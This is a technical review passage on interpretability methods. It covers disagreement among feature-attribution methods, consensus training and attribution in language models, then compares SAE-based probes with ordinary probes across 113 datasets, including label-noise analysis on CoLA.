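An attribution method explains a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Suppose a classifier files the headline "Chipmaker shares fall after weak forecast" under business news. A method might give "shares" a high positive score, because the word made "business" more likely, and "after" a score near zero. Datasets come with correct labels, which settle disagreements between two probes on a yes-or-no question, but they seldom include correct attribution scores. When two attribution methods rank the words differently, there is therefore usually no correct ranking to check them against.

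Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made an early attempt to measure how much attribution methods disagree. They compared six:

| Method | Score for each feature |
|---|---|
| LIME | Its coefficient in a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input |
| KernelSHAP | An estimate of its Shapley value, the average change in the output when the feature is added, over all orders of adding the features |
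| Gradient | The slope of the output with respect to the feature |
| Gradient × Input | The same slope times the feature's value |
| SmoothGrad | The average slope over many noisy copies of the input |
| Integrated Gradients | The average slope on a straight line from a baseline input, such as all zeros, times the feature's distance from the baseline |

These methods can disagree even on a very simple model. If the output is $3a + b$ and the input has $a=1$ and $b=10$, Gradient and SmoothGrad give $a$ a score of 3 and $b$ a score of 1. Gradient × Input, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline, give them scores of 3 and 10. The two pairs rank the features in opposite orders, although all four calculations are correct.

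### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based the six measures on these answers.

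Here are invented scores for the headline, ranked by absolute size:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shares +0.50 | shares +0.90 |
| 2 | forecast +0.30 | fall +0.70 |
| 3 | chipmaker −0.20 | chipmaker +0.50 |
| 4 | weak +0.10 | forecast +0.40 |
| 5 | fall +0.05 | weak +0.20 |
| 6 | after +0.01 | after +0.10 |

Four of the measures use only the top $k$ features of each method. With $k=4$ they come to:

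| Measure | Share of the $k$ features that are... | Words that qualify | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | in both top-$k$ lists | shares, forecast, chipmaker | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | in both lists at the same rank | shares, chipmaker | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | in both lists with the same sign | shares, forecast | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | in both lists with the same rank and sign | shares | 0.25 |

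The other two measures use all the features, or a set that the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the example, "fall" moves by three places, "forecast" by two and "weak" by one, so the squares add up to 14 and $r_s = 0.6$. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Here it is 11 of 15, or 0.73.

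These values are hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. With seven features and $k=5$, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be zero for two lists that are almost the same. This would happen if method B put one extra word first and otherwise kept A's order, because every other word would move down a place.

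### Measured disagreement

Two of the four datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, each labeled as high or low risk of reoffending, and German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model on each dataset. They also explained the predictions of an LSTM (an older type of language network) that classified news texts by topic, and of ResNet-18, an image classifier. For methods that rely on random samples, they increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so chance variation within a method probably explains little of the disagreement.

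On COMPAS, Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Every pairing across these two groups disagreed strongly. This is the same split as in the $3a+b$ example.

Disagreement was worse on the news texts, where the top $k$ was 11 words out of an average of about 44. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which is too strong because small shifts in rank easily lower this measure. The rank correlations are more informative. They were about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others.

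On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments of each image while the other two scored single pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the methods themselves.

All of these figures are averages over test items. Krishna and colleagues also plot the distributions, which matter more to someone who has to explain one decision. A mean rank correlation of 0.5 could come from moderate agreement about every defendant, or from identical rankings for three quarters of them and exactly opposite rankings for the rest. For the neural network on COMPAS, the standard errors of the means were below 0.01, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Even a precisely estimated average therefore doesn't rule out a negative correlation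 for a particular defendant. The count doesn't show how common negative correlations are, because a few of the 1,482 test defendants would be enough to put a pair among those ten.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. According to the paper's appendix, each pair came from the defendant on whom the two methods had the highest rank correlation. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When choosing between the two, they often cited a method's theory or recency (33%), or how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide here, because one reason to explain a model is to find out where it departs from what people expect. Of the 14 respondents who had encountered disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five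 had no way to resolve them, and two would turn to some measure of faithfulness.

### What a disagreement means

Many practitioners assume that if two explanations conflict, at least one is wrong. One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest that methods may produce "differently false explanations" of complex models.

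Alternatively, the methods may measure different quantities. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that all six methods, and two others, approximate the model near the input with a simpler function. They differ in what counts as near and in how they penalise errors, so there is no general reason to expect them to agree.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example with a single feature. The output is $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ and the input is $x=1$, where the curve has almost flattened out. The slope there is 0.034, so Gradient and Gradient × Input make the feature look nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives it

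$$\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993,$$

which is the whole difference between $f(1)$ and $f(0)$. Both numbers are right. Changing the feature slightly would do almost nothing, and setting it to zero would remove the entire output. A loan applicant who wonders whether a small pay rise would help needs the first number, while someone asking what income contributed compared with having none needs the second.

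Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend several checks before reporting a substantive disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline, and treat absent features the same way. Each should also have a small approximation error. Krishna and colleagues addressed approximation error, but their six methods differ on the other points by design, which makes much of the disagreement they measured unsurprising.

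This explanation is convincing for the disagreement among the gradient methods, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution is correct. A method can still estimate its own quantity badly or measure something other than what the user needs. Detecting either problem requires independent evidence about the model, such as the known decision rules that researchers have used to test gradient attribution.

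Faithfulness scores are a common substitute when the rules are unknown, but they can conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three standard tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first test, sufficiency, measures the drop in the model's score when only the selected words remain, which should be small. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those words are removed, which should be large. Infidelity compares the changes in output that the attribution scores predict with the actual changes.

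An invented film review that contains "terrible", "awful" and "slow" shows how the first two can conflict. Suppose the model gives the full review a 0.9 probability of being negative. "Terrible" and "awful" are interchangeable to the model: either alone, or both together, give 0.8. "Slow" alone gives 0.6, and adding either of the others brings it to 0.9. One explanation selects "terrible" and another selects "slow":

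| Selected word | Drop if only it remains (lower is better) | Drop if it is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| slow | 0.3 | 0.1 |

"Terrible" scores higher on sufficiency because it nearly supports the prediction by itself, while "slow" scores higher on comprehensiveness because "awful" makes up for the loss of "terrible". Explanations with similar faithfulness scores can also differ. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), several kinds of explanation for ChatGPT's answers scored about equally on faithfulness but disagreed strongly with one another.

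### Training models so that explanations agree

Another response to disagreement is to change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) train small neural networks on tabular data with an extra loss term that rewards correlation between Gradient and Integrated Gradients scores, in both raw values and ranks. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy.

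With the weight at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods on a dataset of California house prices rose from 87% to 96% on unseen data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, which cut the network's lead over a linear model by about half. Accuracy hardly changed on a bank marketing dataset.

The starting value of 87% is odd, because Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between these two methods. The datasets differ, but the two papers probably also calculate Integrated Gradients differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe it as the average gradient along the path and don't mention multiplying by the feature's distance from the baseline. In their results, it also behaves much more like Gradient than like Gradient × Input. If they did leave out the multiplication, the name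 "Integrated Gradients" refers to different quantities in the two papers.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked that the higher agreement didn't come from uninformative explanations by adding random "junk" features and counting how often one appeared among a method's top five. In most cases consensus training made this rarer or changed it little. On an electricity dataset, the rate for LIME fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. The main exception was SHAP on the housing data, where the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4% even though the methods agreed more. The paper concludes that the training does not corrupt explanations, which seems fair overall but too reassuring for SHAP on the housing data.

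Some researchers have treated agreement as evidence of faithfulness, which *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) calls "evaluation-by-agreement". But methods can agree because they fail in the same way. On the flat part of the curve $1-e^{-5x}$, Gradient and SmoothGrad with a little noise both give scores near zero, so they agree but miss the feature's contribution. Sarpong and Commey also describe an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, which both query the model on artificial inputs. A model can discriminate on real data but not on those artificial inputs, so both methods could wrongly indicate that race plays no role.

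### Attribution in language models

Language models add a further source of disagreement, because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs to look at "black".

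Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, an open-weight model, as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier answer tokens received 29% of the total attribution, more than the question (25%). When Nguyen held those tokens fixed and attributed the output only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably (rank correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking).

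Which number the scores explain also made a difference. A model first gives each candidate token a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Nguyen explained the same token's logit, probability and log-probability in turn. The rank correlations between the three sets of results ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, and on average the top-five lists had only about half of their tokens in common. The lowest correlation was between probability $p$ and log-probability, although one always rises with the other. Their gradients are related by

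$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p,$$

so at any single point they rank the features identically. Integrated Gradients averages over a whole path, however, and for the probability the factor $p$ gives more weight to the points where the model is already confident.

These changes within one method are about as large as the differences between LIME and other methods on Krishna and colleagues' news texts, though the models and tasks are too different for a close comparison. Some of the reordering may come from numerical error. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. On a subset of 60 questions, the typical discrepancy was still 47% of that change with 200 steps along the path. Comparing rankings from two step counts would show how much of the reordering comes from this error.

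There are still few direct comparisons of several attribution methods on recent language models. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares SHAP and Integrated Gradients on individual sentences for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Integrated Gradients performed worst, missing relevant words such as "noise" in a negative sentence. However, these are only examples, and the paper proposes a rival method.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asks models to explain their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. For some models, the features they scored as most important often differed from the ones that would flip the decision if changed. Both kinds of explanation could be right, because a feature can contribute a lot to a decision even if changing that feature alone wouldn't reverse it.

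Disagreement may still be useful as a warning about particular inputs. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found that agreement between methods varied by category of text and fell when a text was ambiguous, and proposed using agreement to detect when the model is uncertain. The model's own probabilities also indicate uncertainty and take much less computation, so agreement needs to outperform that baseline.

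## 113 datasets: SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAE probes outperform ordinary ones. They expected ordinary probes to win when training data are plentiful and clean, but thought SAE probes might do better when data are scarce or misleading. Most of the study therefore compares the two in difficult training conditions.

### The tasks and the probes

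Each of the 113 datasets is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a passage contains the phrase "living room" or whether a piece of code is in Python. Others are hard, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The rest cover topics like the occupations of historical figures, the emotions in tweets and the diseases in medical texts.

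The main experiments use the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B and take activations from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. Kantamneni and colleagues trained five baselines on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
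- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network

Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC, although three of the others can learn curved boundaries that it can't.

Each SAE probe uses the top 16 or 128 latents of an SAE that has about 16,000, 131,000 or a million in total. The total number of latents made little difference, but SAEs with more latents active on each token gave better probes. This fits the argument that SAE probes perform worse because of what the SAE leaves out.

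Using one layer for every task may slightly favour the baselines. A concept that a few latents capture at another layer may be spread over many latents at layer 20. That would hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than it would hurt logistic regression, which can combine thousands of weak signals.

### The quiver of arrows

Someone who already has five baselines needs to know how much SAE probes would add to them. Kantamneni and colleagues measure this with a design they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. For each dataset, they train all the baselines, choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on the test data. Then they add the SAE probes to the set and choose again. If $P$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

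$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P \cup S)} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(P)}, \qquad p^*(Q) = \arg\max_{p \in Q} \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{val}}_{p}.$$

Here is an invented example with one baseline and one SAE probe:

| | Baseline, validation | SAE probe, validation | Baseline, test | SAE probe, test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 | +0.03 |
| Dataset B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
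| Dataset C | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 |

The average gain is slightly negative, even though the SAE probe does better on two of the three test sets. On dataset B, its lead on the validation data was luck. On dataset C, the SAE probe would have been the better choice, but nobody could have known that from the validation scores.

With plentiful, balanced and clean data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. AUC did not change on the other 99 tasks, so the average understates the effect on the 14. For example, an average loss of 0.001 across all 113 tasks would mean an average loss of about 0.008 across those 14.

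Adding several SAE probes at once also makes it more likely that one will do well on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this puts SAE probes at a disadvantage, but a practitioner with the same tools would face the same problem. They also directly compared the test AUC of the best SAE probe with that of the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse.

The quiver selects one method per dataset and uses it for every example. If two probes have the same test AUC, choosing between them therefore gains nothing, even if they misrank different sentences. The paper's abstract calls the design an ensemble method, which could mislead readers, because the quiver never combines the scores of two probes. The 14 tasks therefore show how often validation data favoured an SAE probe, but not which examples each method gets right. Finding that out would require a two-by-two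 table of paired counts for each dataset.

### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

The first difficult condition is a shortage of training examples. With very few examples, many probes had perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAE probes. The procedure therefore often chose SAE probes, but this is not evidence that they were better. Test AUC did not improve meaningfully at any training size.

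The second condition varied the share of positive examples in the training data. The procedure tended to choose SAE probes when one class was very rare, but again this brought no meaningful gain on the test data.

In the third condition, label noise, they flipped some of the training labels and tested on clean ones. The validation labels were also noisy, so they could not reliably choose a method from the quiver. Instead, they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe had the higher AUC in many combinations of dataset and noise level, but no meaningful advantage on average.

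The fourth condition is distribution shift. For eight tasks, probes trained on ordinary data were tested on 300 altered examples. Three test sets were translations into other languages, and two came from an existing collection of harder grammar and entailment examples. The last three, about historical figures, had altered names or cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe here too.

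On Llama-3.1-8B, the first three conditions gave the same overall result as on Gemma. With plentiful clean data, SAE probes did much better than the baselines on a few datasets, which hadn't happened with Gemma, but they still had no significant advantage overall. The replication didn't test distribution shift, so the evidence on that condition comes from eight tasks and one model.

### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

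All of these probes use only the last token of a text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had reported a slight lead for SAE probes that use every token. Their evidence came from one synthetic dataset about biological weapons, and they used max-pooling, which records each latent's largest value anywhere in the text:

$$\bar z_i = \max_t z_{t,i}.$$

If the living-room latent has the values 0, 6, 0 and 1 on four tokens, its pooled value is 6. This makes sense for a latent, because one high value is enough to suggest that the concept occurs somewhere. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled each coordinate of the raw activations for their baseline, which makes much less sense because single coordinates rarely mean anything. The pooled vector mixes coordinates from different tokens and may resemble none of the tokens' activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this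 baseline works poorly, so beating it is weak evidence for SAE probes.

They built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to use. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the attention-pooled probe computes the score

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}.$$

Training produces two vectors. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ is used like an ordinary probe's weights. Suppose three tokens have $x_t \cdot q$ equal to 0, 2 and 0, and $x_t \cdot v$ equal to −1, 3 and −1. The middle token gets a weight of 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each, so the score is about 2.1. A probe with the same $v$ that used only the last token would give a score of −1.

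The share of datasets on which SAE probes win depends heavily on these choices:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, chosen by validation AUC | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen by validation AUC | 8.7% |

Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 random datasets, but their table of results lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The AUCs in that table give the same three counts if a win requires a lead of more than 0.005.

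Mean AUC over the 46 datasets hardly changes despite the improvement from 2.2% to 19.6%. It is 0.919 for the last-token SAE probe and 0.924 for the max-pooled one, compared with 0.934 for logistic regression on the last token and 0.940 for the attention-pooled probe. Max-pooling helps the SAE probe on some datasets and harms it on others, such as a task about physical common sense, where its AUC falls from 0.854 to 0.790.

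### Where SAE probes win

These are the nine datasets on which the max-pooled SAE probe beats last-token logistic regression by more than 0.005:

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines labelled "Trump" | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Headlines labelled "Iran" | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
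| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Questions about beliefs | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Sad tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |

Most of these tasks concern a text's topic or tone, which a word anywhere in the text can reveal. A probe that sees only the last token may miss that word, while max-pooling preserves it. Max-pooling does badly on tasks that depend on how the parts of a text fit together. On the task of detecting when one sentence neither follows from nor contradicts another, the max-pooled SAE probe has an AUC of 0.742, against 0.856 for logistic regression. This pattern is plausible, but it was noticed in these same 46 datasets, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

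The pattern also has more to do with pooling than with SAEs. The attention-pooled probe matches or beats the SAE probe on four of the nine tasks and comes within 0.002 of it on two more. The SAE probe has a larger lead only on the questions about beliefs, entertainment news and digestive diseases. Its fourth win in the final comparison is on a set of true and false common-sense claims, where the last-token SAE probe scores 0.708 and both baselines score about 0.70.

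These four tasks have little in common, and three of the leads are about 0.01 or less. The largest lead, 0.031 on digestive diseases, shrinks to 0.009 against another baseline in the same table, which joins the main components of every token's activation and scores 0.677. With a test set of a few hundred examples, a lead of that size could easily be chance. A paired bootstrap on each dataset would show which wins are real.

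The same table shows that SAE probes would add little even with a perfect selection rule. If an oracle used the test results to choose between the last-token and attention-pooled baselines on each dataset, mean AUC would be 0.944. Letting it also choose the last-token or max-pooled SAE probe would raise this to 0.945. The gain is small partly because many of the tasks are too easy to separate good methods. Ordinary logistic regression already has an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46.

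### The "living room" latent

The results under distribution shift are easier to explain, because Kantamneni and colleagues examined some of the probes in detail. One latent almost solves the living-room task by itself on English text, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC drops to 0.64 when the test passages are in French.

To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. In an earlier account of the work, they attributed this to the Gemma SAEs having learned mainly from English text. A latent that perfectly detected "control group" in English likewise missed the phrase in Spanish, German and French.

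An AUC of 0.64 is still better than chance, which is odd for a latent that is inactive on the French phrase. If the latent is zero on every negative passage and active on a share $f$ of the positive ones, its AUC is

$$f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{f}{2},$$

so 0.64 would mean that it is active on 28% of the positive passages. It might respond to other words in those passages, or to English words left in the translation. A weak signal spread over all the passages could give the same AUC. Someone would have to read the passages on which the latent is active to tell these apart.

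Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the poor results came from probes relying on spurious latents. For each of three tasks, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight latents. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put latents last if they seemed spurious given the shift. If spurious latents were the problem, a probe built from only the most relevant latents should do better on shifted data.

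For living rooms, the eight latents were:

| Rank by o1 | Description, shortened | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions for travellers | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
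| 7 | Computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Scientific experiments and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Reducing the probe from eight latents to the top one raised its AUC by 0.024 on French and by 0.052 on the shifted data for the entailment task. For the third task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports an "increase" of 0.077 after pruning. But it also concludes that this task needs all eight latents, and its appendix lists the task as one on which pruning failed, so the AUC must have fallen by 0.077.

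Even where pruning helped, the gain was small compared with the loss from the shift. The living-room latent lost 0.35 from English to French, so removing the other latents could not restore most of the performance. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that relevant latents fail to generalise. The translation results support this for the living-room task, but they have no comparable test for the other two tasks.

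The table also shows a risk of pruning latents by their descriptions. o1 ranked the latent for scientific equipment last, but it has the highest AUC on French. Its lead over the living-room latent is less than 0.01, well within the noise for 300 examples, but it does much better than several of the others. The rank correlation between o1's ranking and AUC on French is 0.17 across all eight latents and 0.75 without the scientific one. The latent's description may be wrong, or the French test set may contain a quirk that the latent detects. Kantamneni and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not investigate them.

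### An earlier result and its correction

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues published a forum post that was much more favourable to SAE probes, after a two-week research sprint. It covered over 60 datasets and recommended SAE probes for scarce data, noisy labels and inspecting datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They won on as many as 40% of the datasets when 30% of the training labels were flipped, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels.

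Some of these wins were on tasks that particularly suit SAE probes. Under label noise, SAE probes had their largest leads on tasks of detecting whether a text contains a given phrase. A single latent often detects such a phrase, and a probe that relies on that latent can't easily fit the wrong labels. The post also reported that SAE probes tended to do better, relative to the baselines, on tasks that a single latent could solve.

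However, win rates don't show the size of each win or loss. The post noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses with small training sets. The paper instead relies mainly on the average change in AUC from adding SAE probes, and it covers nearly twice as many datasets.

In February 2025, they withdrew the recommendation in a correction at the top of the post. They later described a recurring pattern in the project, in which a promising result for SAE probes disappeared once they had worked harder on the baseline. This happened with max-pooling and with the use of latents to find flaws in datasets, which logistic regression turned out to do as well.

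### Other ways of judging SAEs

To test whether better SAEs produce better probes, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, this time on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. Probes built on newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Different ways of using the latents might also help. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over all tokens, used the whole dictionary instead of the top $k$, and binarised each latent, setting it to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their baselines used only a single token, so some of the gain may come from pooling. When Kantamneni and colleagues added binarisation with the same threshold to their max-pooled probes, the results got worse. But they still used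 only 128 selected latents, so they did not test the full method.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, also reports that SAE probes did better than other methods at detecting personal data when labels were noisy and when text was not in English. The non-English result is the opposite of what happened with the living-room latent. One possible reason is that Goodfire trained its own SAEs for the task, whereas the Gemma SAEs were general-purpose.

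A broader objection is that probing is a poor test of what SAEs are for. Kantamneni and colleagues call it a proxy for usefulness and note that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little. Logistic regression already uses labels to learn a direction that separates the two classes, so it may not need an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the true features should be. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* packages the tasks as software, so other researchers can already run them on new SAEs.

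Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. All 113 tasks start with a known concept and labelled examples of it, so poor results on them are compatible with this view. But the living-room latent is a problem for discovery too, because someone who searched French texts with it and trusted its description could wrongly conclude that the texts never mention living rooms.

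## Mislabelled sentences and a punctuation shortcut

Using AUC to compare probes on the 113 datasets assumes that the labels are correct and that a probe must detect the intended property to predict them. Kantamneni and colleagues found reasons to doubt both assumptions when they read the texts that activated particular latents. A grammar dataset seemed to contain many wrong labels, and in a dataset of human and AI writing, the end of a text often revealed whether a human or an AI wrote it.

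### Sentences that look ungrammatical

The grammar dataset is CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman took its 10,657 English sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles (*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, 2018). Linguists invent such sentences to make a point about grammar and mark the bad ones with an asterisk. CoLA's labels are mostly these original judgements, and about 70% of the sentences are labelled acceptable. Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences whose only fault is breaking a schoolbook rule, such as the one against ending with a preposition.

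Latent 369585, from the Gemma SAE with a million latents, has an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA by itself and seems to respond to ungrammatical text. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the sentences labelled "grammatical" that activated it most. The top five include "He will can go", "An example of these substances be tobacco." and "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." They then listed the sentences labelled "grammatical" that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. These include "Susan hopes herself to sleep.", "In front of them happen." and the tobacco sentence, which is the only one in both lists.

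Most of these sentences do look ungrammatical, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that CoLA is partly mislabelled. "He will can go" may have lost its asterisk when the dataset was compiled, since Warstadt and colleagues estimate that errors in reading the source PDFs affect 1–2% of the sentences. But the latent is wrong about the Gilgamesh sentence and another of its five, which the linguists correctly labelled grammatical. English allows a speaker to move a verb phrase to the front for emphasis, and both sentences use this construction.

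The latent also misses real errors. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Kantamneni and Engels give a random sample of sentences that are labelled ungrammatical in CoLA but that the latent does not flag. In the sample, "Any lion is generally majestic" is arguably acceptable, but "The bear sniff" is not.

### Three language models as judges

To test their suspicion, Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. This differed from the original label for 25% of the sentences. When Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 sentences, the students' majority vote differed from the original label for 13%.

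Kantamneni and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on raw activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only latent 369585. All three were near 75% accurate on held-out sentences with corrected labels. The original labels were about as accurate, because the judges upheld 75% of them.

On the sentences whose labels the judges had overturned, however, the single latent did better than the SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. Subhash and Josh had seen the latent do best in their earlier version of the experiment and called it a real-world example of SAE probes excelling on label noise.

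### The arithmetic of the overturned labels

That conclusion does not follow from the scores alone. Let $m$ be the share of sentences with overturned labels. Let $u$ be the share of those on which a classifier agrees with the original label, and $v$ the same share for all other sentences. With only two classes, a classifier that disagrees with an overturned label must agree with the corrected one. Its accuracy on the overturned sentences is therefore $1-u$, and its overall accuracy on the two sets of labels is

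$$A_{\text{orig}} = (1-m)\,v + m\,u, \qquad A_{\text{corr}} = (1-m)\,v + m\,(1-u).$$

So any classifier that fits the original labels less closely on these sentences automatically scores higher on them. Here are invented results for 1,000 sentences, with $m = 0.25$ as in the experiment:

| | Right on the 250 overturned | Right on the other 750 | Accuracy, corrected labels | Accuracy, original labels |
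|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75 (30%) | 675 (90%) | 75% | 85% |
| Single latent | 125 (50%) | 625 (83.3%) | 75% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 125 (50%) | 375 (50%) | 50% | 50% |

On the overturned sentences, the latent is 20 points more accurate than logistic regression, but only as accurate as a coin toss. The two classifiers have the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so they are equally useful for detecting ungrammatical sentences by the judges' standard. This means that the latent's extra correct answers on the overturned sentences are offset by an equal number of extra errors on the others. There are three times as many of those, so its accuracy on them is 6.7 points lower than logistic regression's.

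The equal overall accuracy rules out one explanation, that the latent behaves like logistic regression with random errors added. Random errors would raise the score on the overturned sentences but lower the overall accuracy, as the coin toss shows. The latent must therefore be tracking something the judges also respond to.

Subhash and Josh suggest that a single latent cannot overfit to wrong labels. But the test sentences were held out, so logistic regression couldn't have memorised their labels. It can agree with wrong labels on new sentences only if those labels follow a pattern it learned from the training data. Random mistakes have no such pattern, which may be why SAE probes had no average advantage when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random. In CoLA, the pattern could be a systematic mistake, or linguists may accept constructions that the judges reject, such as fronted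 verb phrases. In the second case, logistic regression does worse on the overturned sentences because it has learned more of the linguists' grammar.

### Separating a better concept from a weaker fit

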